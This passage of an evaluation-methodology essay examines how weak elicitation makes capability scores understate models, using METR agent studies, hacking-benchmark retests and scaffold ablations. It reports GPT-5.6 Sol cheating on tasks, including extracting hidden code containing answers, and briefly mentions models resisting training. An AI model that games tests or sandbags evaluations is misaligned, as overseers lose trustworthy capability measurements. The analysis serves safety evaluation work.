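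Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had one above 20. Fine-tuning, where a technique needed it, usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed no training at all. On two sets of maths problems, it helped a 62-billion-parameter model more than switching to a version almost nine times as large. Researchers described the method in 2022, two years after GPT-3 came out, so someone who had refined GPT-3's prompts in 2020 until scores stopped improving could easily have missed it.

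Evaluators can express their margin in the same unit. The hypothetical hacking model scores 30% against a threshold of 50%. If models of its family gain 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, the 20-point margin corresponds to a 100-fold increase. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would add 7 points, and one with a gain of 20 would add 13. If the two gains multiplied, together they would bring the model exactly to the threshold.

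Davidson and colleagues leave open whether such gains multiply, and their estimates are rough in other ways. They ran no experiments, and could often calculate only a lower bound from other people's results. The inventors of a technique may also have chosen benchmarks that favored it. One model trained to use tools gained more than a factor of 20 on factual and mathematical questions but nothing on translation. The survey supports the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues recommend, but gives little help in choosing its size. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to extend the estimates into the future, but warned that their write-up contained a lot of guesswork.

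METR (2024) studied the same problem experimentally, running agents built on successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, with 500,000 tokens for each. In a simple scaffold, the raw pretrained model succeeded about 5% of the time and OpenAI's June 2023 release about 30%, a gain METR put at 26 percentage points. METR then changed the scaffold by adding tools, reworking the prompts, and training a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. Success rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

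METR tentatively concluded that large further gains are not easy once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. Of the evidence from this period, this most strongly supports the claim that elicitation was sufficient, but it is less reassuring for the hypothetical model, which has a margin of 20 points. Both scores had an error of about 6 points either way. If the errors were independent, the gain could have been anywhere from about zero to 16 points, and 16 points would be most of that margin. The gain was not statistically significant, but this does not show that it was small.

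METR gave reasons why its results could overstate or understate the gains from elicitation. They could be overstated because METR chose tasks of a difficulty that suited its agents, which exaggerates differences between them, and spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. They could be understated because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, which offered one kind of training, and left several obvious techniques untried. It expected "substantial headroom to remain". Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent, so the number of features in a scaffold or hours spent building it is a poor measure of how well it elicits capabilities.

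### METR's evaluation of the o1 models

Later in 2024, METR had about ten days of access to test o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. Neither model outperformed the best public model METR had already evaluated. But a few days' work on the scaffold had improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR reported that it could not confidently give an upper bound on what the models could do.

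Ten days was short by METR's standards. Its *Autonomy evals guide* describes a level of elicitation that an experienced small team could "hopefully" reach within a month. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) says METR's resources for the o1 tests were well below the level labelled conservative in its example protocol. METR expected its results to be underestimates because the agents had little compute time and the staff had little time to improve the scaffolds.

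METR's March finding did not hold for the new models. One plausible reason is that METR had built its scaffolds around models that reasoned much less before acting. When scores stop rising with more engineering, as when they stop rising with more tokens, the plateau applies only to the model tested.

METR had better evidence than the slope of its curve, because it had read the failures. The share of failures with easy fixes gives some indication of how much further scores could rise. METR counted about 70% of the observed failures as spurious, on a broad definition. One of its researchers said that with earlier models, a small amount of effort could fix about half of the spurious failures.

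Those proportions would be enough to reverse the conclusion about the hypothetical hacking model, which fails 70% of its tasks. If 70% of those failures are spurious and half of the spurious ones are easy to fix, repairs could add 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 25 points, and raise the score from 30% to just under 55%. That is the most those repairs could add, because it assumes that every repaired attempt succeeds, and in practice some agents would get past the fault and then fail for a reason that isn't spurious.

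Agents built on GPT-4o were similar to the o1 models in this respect. METR reviewed roughly 150 of their failures and judged that changes not specific to one task could plausibly fix around half of them.

An evaluator who reads a large sample of failures and finds hardly any with easy fixes has a stronger argument than a flat curve alone provides. The argument is still incomplete because, as METR acknowledges in its guide, some easily fixed limitations never appear as a specific failure. For example, a model that would have done better if asked to make a plan just gives a wrong answer, without the kind of error message that a malformed command leaves.

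### Low scores that later teams beat

The most direct way to test a claim that a model can't do something is to have a second team try again with the same model. Two such attempts in 2024 tested hacking ability.

Meta's CyberSecEval 2 is a benchmark that includes finding and exploiting memory errors in small programs. Meta reported that no language model did well and concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. In its tests, the model received a program's source code and had to return a single answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, reran the tests with a system called Naptime, which let the model reason, browse the code, run scripts, use a debugger and check whether its answer worked, over as many as 16 steps. They also gave each model several independent attempts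 and kept the best.

On the buffer overflow tests, Meta's published score for GPT-4 Turbo was 5% of the maximum. Glazunov and Brand got 2% when they repeated the original procedure, and 20% when they took the best of twenty attempts. With Naptime, the same model scored 71% in one attempt and 100% in ten. Every success under the original procedure was a partial solution worth half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected scores under that procedure to level off at around 50% however many attempts they made. An evaluator who only increased the number of attempts could therefore have seen scores plateau at about half of what the model achieved with Naptime.

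On the second set of tests, which covered more complex memory errors, a more careful comparison still shows a large gain, but one much smaller than the headline rise from 24% to 76%. The model that reached 76% was GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 16% in Meta's tests. Some of the gain had nothing to do with elicitation, because several programs contained an easy crash that the benchmark's designers had not intended, and the old set-up missed some real crashes. After Glazunov and Brand removed the easy crash and gave both set-ups the same crash detector, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% with the original prompt and 55% with Naptime, taking the best of twenty attempts each time.

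The other retest used InterCode-CTF, a collection of 100 hacking exercises at high-school level. In Palisade Research's *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported that their agent solved 95% of the 85 exercises they kept after removing unusable ones. They compared this with 29% in an earlier Google DeepMind paper. But DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.0, while Palisade's best agent used GPT-4o to act and o1-preview to plan, so the comparison does not separate the effect of better elicitation from that of better models.

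Turtayev and colleagues also report the results needed for a fairer comparison. In the benchmark's original agent design, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 exercises with one attempt at each and 43 with ten attempts. In the new design, it solved 79 with five attempts, even when GPT-4o also did the planning. The changes were ordinary. The agent saw its full history instead of only the last few steps, had more turns, had common tools preinstalled, and reasoned before each action. Its score rose steadily over weeks of work.

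Turtayev and colleagues worried that GPT-4o might have seen the answers in training. When they told an agent to submit answers without doing the exercises, it got nine right. Seven of those were probably simple enough to solve at once, but the check did not settle whether the model had seen the answers. Memorised answers could inflate the final score of 79, but they are a less likely explanation for the rise from 43, because both tests used the same model with the same training data.

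| Test | Model | Original design, one attempt | Original design, several attempts | New design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% (twenty) | 100% (ten) |
| Complex memory errors, easy crash removed | GPT-4 Turbo | 12% | 32% (twenty, better crash detection) | 55% (twenty) |
| InterCode-CTF | GPT-4o | 31% | 51% (ten) | 93% (five) |

In each case the first evaluators had left out something any competent user would have supplied, such as room to reason or enough turns to finish. METR's 8-point gain came on top of a reasonable agent and a model that OpenAI had already trained well. The size of the elicitation gap therefore seems to depend heavily on how good the starting set-up is. These cases don't show how often a published low score is badly wrong, because a team that tries to beat such a score and fails has less reason to publish.

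An elicitation idea can fail with one model and work with the next. On the buffer overflow tests, Naptime raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's score over twenty attempts only from 19% to 21%. A team that had developed its tools on that model would probably have abandoned them and missed the large gain with GPT-4 Turbo. Davidson and colleagues found more generally that many enhancements become effective only in sufficiently large models. Evaluators therefore need to retry rejected ideas when a stronger model arrives.

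Even the rejection may have been a mistake caused by the prompt. Glazunov and Brand noticed that smaller models were held back because the fact that the program contained a vulnerability was missing from the Naptime prompt. When they added one sentence asking for the vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

The retests showed that the earlier scores understated what the models could do, which refuted the broad claim that these models were poor at hacking. Neither retest showed that the models were dangerous. Glazunov and Brand thought that language models still needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers, and InterCode-CTF is a set of school exercises. Neither result would have refuted a sufficiency claim with a high enough threshold.

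In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real-world capability, because agents had so far rarely done as well in real situations as on benchmarks. Even a score lowered by weak elicitation can overstate the danger if performance drops more in real situations than better elicitation would have raised the score. This argument rests on past experience, though, and an attacker who builds a better set-up for a real target than the evaluator built for the benchmark would reduce or reverse that drop.

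By 2026, the suspected cause of understated scores had shifted from missing tools to too little work by the AI system itself. Becker (2026), in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, describes METR's first runs of models such as o1-preview on RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks. The models were so clumsy that METR's staff expected the best score to level off quickly as the number of attempts grew, but it kept rising. The score within a single long attempt does usually level off, but Becker points out, in line with Liu and colleagues' results, that a scaffold can get around this by running several shorter attempts and keeping the best.

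Becker expects other benchmarks to understate newer models' capabilities for similar reasons. On PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers, human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. Becker accepts that the agents' shorter time limit was reasonable in April 2025, when they stopped improving after a few hours, but thinks that models from a year later could have used the extra time. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, agents spend at most a few dollars on tasks that would cost hundreds of dollars in human labour.

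Becker did not rerun these benchmarks, so the essay gives reasons to expect higher scores but does not demonstrate them. The resources that large projects have needed provide some support for this expectation. The engineer Carlini used Claude agents to write a C compiler that can compile the Linux kernel, which took weeks of agent time and substantial scaffolding, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. If a model failed a benchmark run with a default scaffold and a budget of a few dollars, that would be weak evidence that it could not complete such a project.

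### When a fine-tuning curve flattens

The curve for fine-tuning shares features with both kinds of curve. Once a team has chosen its data and training method, it can extend the curve mechanically by adding examples or training for longer, but it needs new ideas to find better data or a better method.

Suppose a team trains a model on hacking exercises, tests it on exercises it has not seen, and finds that the last few doublings of the training data barely raised its score. This is good evidence that more data of the same sort, used in the same way, would not help that model much. An attacker with a similar collection of exercises and a similar method would probably level off at about the same score. If the score was still rising when the team ran out of exercises, the results do not support this conclusion.

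A score that has stopped rising with more training may still rise with better data. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment by Haluptzok and co-workers in which a small model that solved 7.5% of a set of programming puzzles was trained on a larger model's solutions. Training on unchecked solutions raised its score to 21.5%. Training only on solutions that the researchers had run and found to work raised it to 38.2%, more than double the gain.

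A plateau with one training method also doesn't show how much another method could extract from the same data. Cobbe and co-workers, whose results Davidson and colleagues also analyse, had 7,500 maths problems for training. They fine-tuned one group of models only to produce correct answers. For a second group, they also trained a copy of each model to judge solutions and used it to choose the best of 100 attempts. A 6-billion-parameter model with such a judge did better than a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The method with a judge used far more computation per question, but an attacker with a valuable target might accept that.

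An evaluator's access also limits which methods they can use. METR thought that full access to GPT-4's weights might have produced substantially stronger results than OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed. The level at which an outside evaluator's scores plateau on such a service is therefore a poor guide to what someone could do with stolen or published weights. All of this also depends on the model learning what it can from the training, which a model that resisted training would not do.

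### Whether training reveals an ability or teaches it

Training can also make a score overstate what the original model could do. A developer whose model passes a dangerous-capability test after fine-tuning may object that the evaluator taught it to pass, and that the model due for release never had the ability. This objection matters when training takes the score over the threshold. If the trained model stays below the threshold, the claim of sufficient elicitation is stronger whether the training revealed an ability or taught one, because the model failed even with the extra help.

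Suppose fine-tuning raised the hypothetical hacking model's score from 30% to 60%. If the developer is about to publish the weights, the objection is weak as long as an attacker could afford the same training and obtain the data. Davidson and colleagues' figures suggest that computation will rarely be the obstacle. Data may be an obstacle if the evaluator used thousands of expert demonstrations that no attacker could collect.

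The difference does matter if customers can't fine-tune the model, because they can't use an ability that the evaluator created by training. But training may instead have brought out an ability that a clever prompt could bring out later, as chain-of-thought prompting did for reasoning. A developer who dismisses the 60% needs evidence that the ability came from the training data. Without that evidence, it is more cautious to treat the result as a warning that a prompt nobody has found yet could bring out the same ability.

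Whether training taught the model an ability or revealed one it already had matters most when the concern is what the model might do by itself. If training taught the model to hack, treating that skill as a danger in the original model would be a false alarm. But the earlier test would have missed a real danger if the model already had the ability and training only revealed it.

The source of the training data gives a rough indication of whether training taught a model new abilities or drew out ones it already had. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests after training on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Much of that gain could have come from those two models. They also cite work by Huang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on its own reasoning, selected by how consistently it reached the same answer.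 The model's scores improved on several benchmarks without any solutions from an outside source.

An evaluator could train one copy of the hacking model on its own successful attempts and another on expert demonstrations, then compare their scores. If the first copy passes 50%, the developer can't easily argue that the skill came from the evaluator's data. If only the second does, it's more likely that the demonstrations taught the model the skill. The test isn't decisive, because a model can also learn a skill by practising, and a model that almost never succeeds has too few successes to learn from.

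## Ablations over prompts, tools and scaffolds

An evaluator can also defend a low score by testing the model with different prompts, tools or scaffolds. If the score stays about the same, the evaluator can argue that the set-up is not what limits the model's performance.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) makes this argument in response to the common complaint that METR's own scaffolds must be worse than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI built for their coding products. METR had tested Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It had tested GPT-5 with Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several actions, other copies rate them, and only the best-rated action is carried out. METR then re-estimated both models' time horizons, using Anthropic's Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5.

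METR resampled its results many times to see how much chance could explain the differences. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also read transcripts of tasks where the new scaffolds did much worse and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Opus 4.5's score with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR tried 32 million, but the preliminary estimate barely changed.

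A figure of 50.7% means that METR could not tell which scaffold was better. A claim of sufficient elicitation also needs a limit on how much better either scaffold might be, which this figure does not provide. METR concludes only that the choice of scaffold doesn't make "a huge difference" for these two models. That would help support a claim with a sevenfold margin, like the one METR had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but would do little to support one with a margin of one and a half, like the one in METR's six-month forecast.

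### Adding, removing and replacing parts

An evaluator can remove a part from the best set-up, add a part to it, or replace the whole scaffold. Researchers usually use "ablation" to mean removing a part. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the rest of the system, including the token budget and the scoring procedure, has to stay fixed for the difference in score to measure the part's effect.

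Removing a part of the setup shows how much that part contributes to the current score. A claim that elicitation was sufficient is about parts the evaluator hasn't tried, so adding or replacing parts tests it much more directly. If the hypothetical hacking model loses ten points without its web browser, the evaluator learns that the browser helps, but not whether a debugger would.

Removing a tool can also make it look useless when another tool does a similar job. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on translating 400 mathematical theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The study covered every combination of three tools: a smaller model trained to draft translations, a search tool for looking up definitions, and feedback from the Lean compiler. Search raised the share of faithful translations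 from 24.5% to 36% when the agent already had the drafting model, but only from 58.75% to 60.5% when it also had compiler feedback. An evaluator who removed search from the full set-up would therefore lower the share by less than two points, because the compiler's error messages supply much of the same information.

A part can also seem worthless because the rest of the set-up has not adapted to it. If an evaluator adds a debugger but leaves the old prompt in place, the model may hardly use it, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that a debugger doesn't help. Removing a part can make it seem more valuable than it is if the rest of the set-up doesn't adapt to its absence. *Harness^2* (2026) removed groups of components from an automatically improved scaffold and measured the loss, but did not rerun the improvement process without them. As the paper notes, this does not test how well the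 process could have compensated.

### Gains that need two changes at once

Suppose the evaluator considers two changes to a hacking agent, a new tool and a longer token budget, and measures these invented scores:

| | Short budget | Longer budget |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20% | 21% |
| With the tool | 21% | 35% |

The score is 20% with neither change, 21% with either change alone and 35% with both. Testing one change at a time would show two gains of one point. If the gains added up, both changes together would bring the score to 22%. The interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both changes are present, is 35 − 21 − 21 + 20 = 13 points. With a threshold of 30%, an evaluator who tried only single additions would wrongly declare the model safe.

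A tool and a longer run might improve results only when combined. For example, a debugger might take hundreds of steps to help, so a short run would end too early to benefit from it, and a longer run without the debugger might repeat the same failed guesses.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Eight possible changes give 8 single additions, 28 pairs and 256 combinations in all. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that components interact, but says that a sequence of one-factor comparisons is usually enough to find the first unsupported claim about a component. That approach is reasonable for working out which component improved the score, but risky for estimating the highest score a model can reach.

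A check that takes less work is to turn on every plausible improvement at once and then remove them one at a time. In the invented example, the evaluator would see 35% straight away, and removing either change would lower the score by 14 points. However, the fullest set-up isn't always the best. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the agent with all three tools scored 60.5%, slightly below the 62% scored by the agent without the drafting model.

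A much larger interaction appeared in September 2026, when ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses, or scaffolds. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

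| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Consider an evaluator who had only the Standard harness and varied the reasoning effort. From medium effort upwards, the successive gains were 16, 5 and 3 points, which looks like a score approaching a ceiling in the sixties. With the Provider Adapter, the same model scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort at all. (Effort makes almost no difference there partly because the score has so little room left to rise.)

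OpenAI had already found this problem with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out each game afresh. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI doesn't give a score for each setting alone, so it's unclear whether the two interact. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra supported its diagnosis.

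ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because a minimal interface shared by all developers makes models easier to compare. Comparing scores from different harnesses defeats that purpose. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the press widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. The 99.9% is the right figure for an upper bound on Astra's ability.

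### How much the choice of scaffold matters

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The model scored about 33% with their own simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. They explain that the leading scaffolds typically use more computation and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and retrying. The 29-point gap therefore combines several kinds of elicitation.

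Those scores are now out of date. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a score of about 74% on the same benchmark for a frontier model in a deliberately minimal scaffold, which might suggest that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested this idea directly. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace, an independent researcher, published the design and predictions before collecting data. The study used five models and three scaffolds, with three attempts per scaffold at each of 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next.

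One scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model makes a plan, carries it out and judges the result, with a separate role for each step. In the planner-executor scaffold, it writes one plan without using tools and then follows it. The scores below are for Level 2, the harder questions. The last column counts runs affected by a software fault as failures, and the other columns leave them out.

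| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Gap, faulty runs excluded | Gap, faulty runs counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted a gap of at least 10 points between the best and worst scaffold for at least one model on the easier questions. Haiku's gap on those questions was 23 points, even with the faulty runs counted. This measure tends to overstate differences between scaffolds, because the highest of three scores minus the lowest can't be negative, so chance alone produces a positive gap. For GPT-5.5, no comparison between two scaffolds was statistically significant.

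The largest gap in the study, 28 points for Opus, depends on the assumption that runs lost to a software error would have succeeded as often as the others. Anthropic's service had begun to return an error code that the company's published software could not read, which ended 314 runs. On the harder questions, Opus lost 43 of its 258 runs with planner-actor-rater this way and none with ReAct. The gap would be 14 points if all the lost runs would have failed anyway, and about 31 if they would all have succeeded.

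The tools also differed, since the ReAct agent had a web browser and the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, excluding the faulty runs, the gap was about 1 point for Opus, 26 for Haiku and 11 for Gemini.

This affects the study's most surprising result, Starace's rejection of the prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. On the easier questions, with faulty runs excluded, the gaps between scaffolds did shrink, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, they were 26, 22 and 28 points. But between the two scaffolds with the same tools, the gaps on the harder questions were 26, 4 and 1. So for Anthropic's models, the evidence against the prediction comes from a comparison in which the tools also changed. A stronger model may well depend less on how its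 steps are organised and still need the right tools.

A claim of sufficient elicitation hardly depends on which part was responsible. Testing Opus only with the ReAct set-up would have missed at least 14 points. An evaluator who compared only the two planning scaffolds would have seen almost no difference and could have argued that the set-up didn't matter.

Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode to control costs, although the original plan was to leave it on. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities would turn it on, and a separate planning step may add less to a model that already plans while reasoning. The gaps on GAIA may therefore not carry over to such tests. On ARC-AGI-3, the better harness still added 36 points at maximum reasoning effort, so reasoning doesn't always make up for a poor scaffold.

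*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) covers far more scaffolds but provides less direct evidence. It aimed to save money by predicting an agent's full benchmark score from a subset of the tasks, using results from 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. The predictions explained up to 90% of the variation in scores when they could draw on other agents with the same scaffold, but this fell to 65% when all the other agents used different scaffolds. The predicted ranking of agents was affected much less, with a correlation of 0.92 between predicted and actual ranks.

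A developer choosing between products may need only the ranking. But a threshold is an absolute score, and Ndzomga's results suggest that absolute scores transfer poorly to a new scaffold. The results don't show how much a scaffold adds, and seven of the eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds each.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that changing the scaffold substantially reordered the models on most benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. This is compatible with the finding of Ndzomga, who used seven benchmarks from the same leaderboard but studied how well some tasks predict an agent's rank on all of them. On GAIA, one specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. To estimate maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues advise running each model in several scaffolds and taking the best result.

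*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score, so even the best average score can understate what an attacker could achieve with several scaffolds. If an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks with each of two scaffolds, and 15 of those tasks are the same, an attacker who tries both can solve 45, although switching scaffolds leaves the average at 30%. Evaluators should therefore report how many tasks the agent solved with at least one set-up, and compare that number with the result of giving a single set-up the same total number of attempts, since extra attempts alone would solve some more tasks.

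### Why a score may stay the same

Some ablations find no difference because the variants are too similar. Testing ten rewordings of a prompt is little better than testing one if they all describe the same approach. METR describes Codex as similar to ReAct, since both are simple loops that take one action after another. Its comparison of Codex with Triframe was a better test because those designs differ more.

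Very different variants can still share a weakness. ARC Prize's Standard harness lost the model's hidden reasoning between moves at every level of reasoning effort, so none of the six scores measured what Astra could do with that reasoning retained. A shared weakness is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it weakens the ablation's support for the claim that elicitation was sufficient without showing that the claim is false. Including the settings that the developer uses in its own products is a good way to expose a shared weakness. Reading failed attempts can also help. OpenAI noticed the fault in the ARC-AGI-3 harness after examining some of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts.

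Evaluators also need to test outside scaffolds fairly. In METR's tests, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR thinks that minor changes, such as a prompt that discourages giving up early, could moderately improve results with both developers' scaffolds. METR therefore compared scaffolds it knew well with others it had only roughly adapted, which makes the finding of no large difference less reassuring.

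A scaffold can also suit an older model better than a newer one. METR originally built Triframe for o1-preview. Its preliminary results suggest that GPT-5 does better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct. If METR had run every model only in Triframe because it had worked before, it would probably have underestimated Opus 4.5. Developers may widen such differences by training a model and its scaffold together. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models performed exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and they speculate that Anthropic trains the two together. METR found no such advantage on its own software tasks, so a scaffold's success on one kind of task is a poor predictor of its success on another.

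Selecting the best set-up on the test tasks can also make a later improvement look harmful. Suppose an evaluator tries ten scaffolds on 100 tasks, and all ten have a true success rate of 30%. Their scores will differ by chance, and if they vary independently, the highest will be about 37% on average. The evaluator adopts that scaffold and adds a tool that raises the true success rate by 5 points. The new version will score about 35% on average, so the tool will seem to have lowered the success rate by about 2 points.

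The inflated 37% is harmless in itself because it errs on the side of caution, but using it as the baseline makes real improvements look useless, so the evaluator stops too soon. Evaluators can avoid this by rerunning the chosen scaffold before comparing anything with it, preferably on tasks that weren't used to choose it. This is the reason for METR's rules on separating development and test tasks. A scaffold can also be overfitted to its benchmark. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) mentions a finding that one official scaffold for τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, gives the model worked examples that overlap with the test, so its score would be a poor standard for judging other scaffolds.

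### Changes in the scoring rule

An evaluator can vary every part of a scaffold and still overlook a choice that affects the result more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that choice was how to score cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with ReAct.

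| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, with the same model and the same runs. By comparison, METR doubted that testing the specialised GPT-5-Codex model instead of GPT-5 would have more than doubled its result with the Codex scaffold. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged a 20-hour horizon too short to be dangerous. That level lies between 11.3 and 71 hours, so a developer who relied on it alone could reach opposite conclusions by changing only the scoring rule.

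None of the three rules for scoring cheating attempts gives a reliable upper bound, and METR did not consider any of the resulting estimates robust. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the score too low. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

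The scoring rule can also change a scaffold's measured effect. METR believes that the wording of a scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats. Suppose a new scaffold helps the model solve five more tasks honestly but also leads it to cheat on five that it used to solve. If cheating counts as failure, the score doesn't change, and the scaffold appears to have no effect. Repeating the comparison under each scoring rule would expose the difference, but it would be better to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

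### What a persuasive ablation table would contain

A persuasive table gives the largest gain that each change could plausibly bring and compares it with the margin. Testing on more tasks lowers this upper limit. If two set-ups both score 30%, with one independent attempt per task, around 30 tasks per set-up are enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the second isn't more than 20 points better. Lowering that limit to 5 points takes about 450 tasks per set-up.

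Small studies can miss much larger gains. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* compared four scaffolds on 15 τ-bench tasks, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o solved ten tasks in the best scaffold and six in the worst, a difference of 27 percentage points. With so few tasks, even that difference could be due to chance. If GPT-4o had solved ten tasks in both scaffolds, the result would still not have ruled out a true gain of 28 points.

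A good table for the hypothetical hacking model, which has a margin of 20 points, might look like this. The figures are invented and assume 450 tasks.

| Set-up | Score | Upper limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Best set-up found on separate tasks | 30% | |
| With a debugger | 31% | 6 points |
| With ten times the token budget | 32% | 7 points |
| With both | 33% | 8 points |
| The developer's own product scaffold | 29% | 4 points |
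| Best set-up without the command line | 12% | none |

All the upper limits are well below the margin. Testing both additions together would reveal any interaction between them, and testing the developer's scaffold guards against a weakness shared by the evaluator's own designs. Removing the command line confirms that the test can detect a change that should matter. If the row without the command line had also shown 30%, the evaluator should have suspected a fault in the tools or the scoring.

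The evaluator should also state how many tasks the model solved in at least one set-up, how much work went into adapting each set-up, and how many of the remaining failures were spurious. If the tasks solved in at least one set-up made up 38% of the total, an attacker who tried every set-up would still fall short of the 50% threshold.

Such a table limits the gain only from the changes it includes, and it is hard to guess which changes those should be. The results supported neither Starace's prediction about stronger models nor the prediction that the planner-executor scaffold would do best on questions with attached files, although only 16 questions had such files. An evaluator who has money for one more row should therefore test a scaffold built by people with different ideas rather than another variation on the evaluator's own scaffold.

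## Dedicated elicitation teams and independent second attempts

A developer can also defend a low score by showing that a capable team tried to raise it and never got the model past the threshold. In one respect, this is more persuasive than a flat curve from a script that raises the token cap, because a team, unlike the script, can notice and fix a missing tool or a faulty scaffold. The strength of this evidence depends on whom the team is meant to represent and how easily someone else could get a higher score.

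### Whom the team has to match

In an essay for Redwood Research, Clymer answers the first question by comparing the team's labour and skill with those of the people it stands in for. If the team has at least as much of both, its failure puts an upper bound on what those people could achieve. His hundred full-time contractors meet this condition for lone terrorists, because they probably outnumber all such terrorists combined and are probably each more skilled.

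Comparing the team to a lone misuser is plausible partly because someone planning an attack in secret can't easily ask for help. Clymer adds that when outsiders publish a better scaffold or training method, the team can read about it too, so the misuser gains no lead. That is only true if the team keeps working after release.

Evaluators also have to compare labour per target. A hundred contractors working for a month put in about 16,000 hours, or 160 hours per task if spread evenly over 100 hacking tasks. One attacker working full time for a year on a single company's network puts in about 2,000 hours, about twelve times as much. A team that stands in for such an attacker should therefore concentrate on a few long tasks, even if its total hours seem ample.

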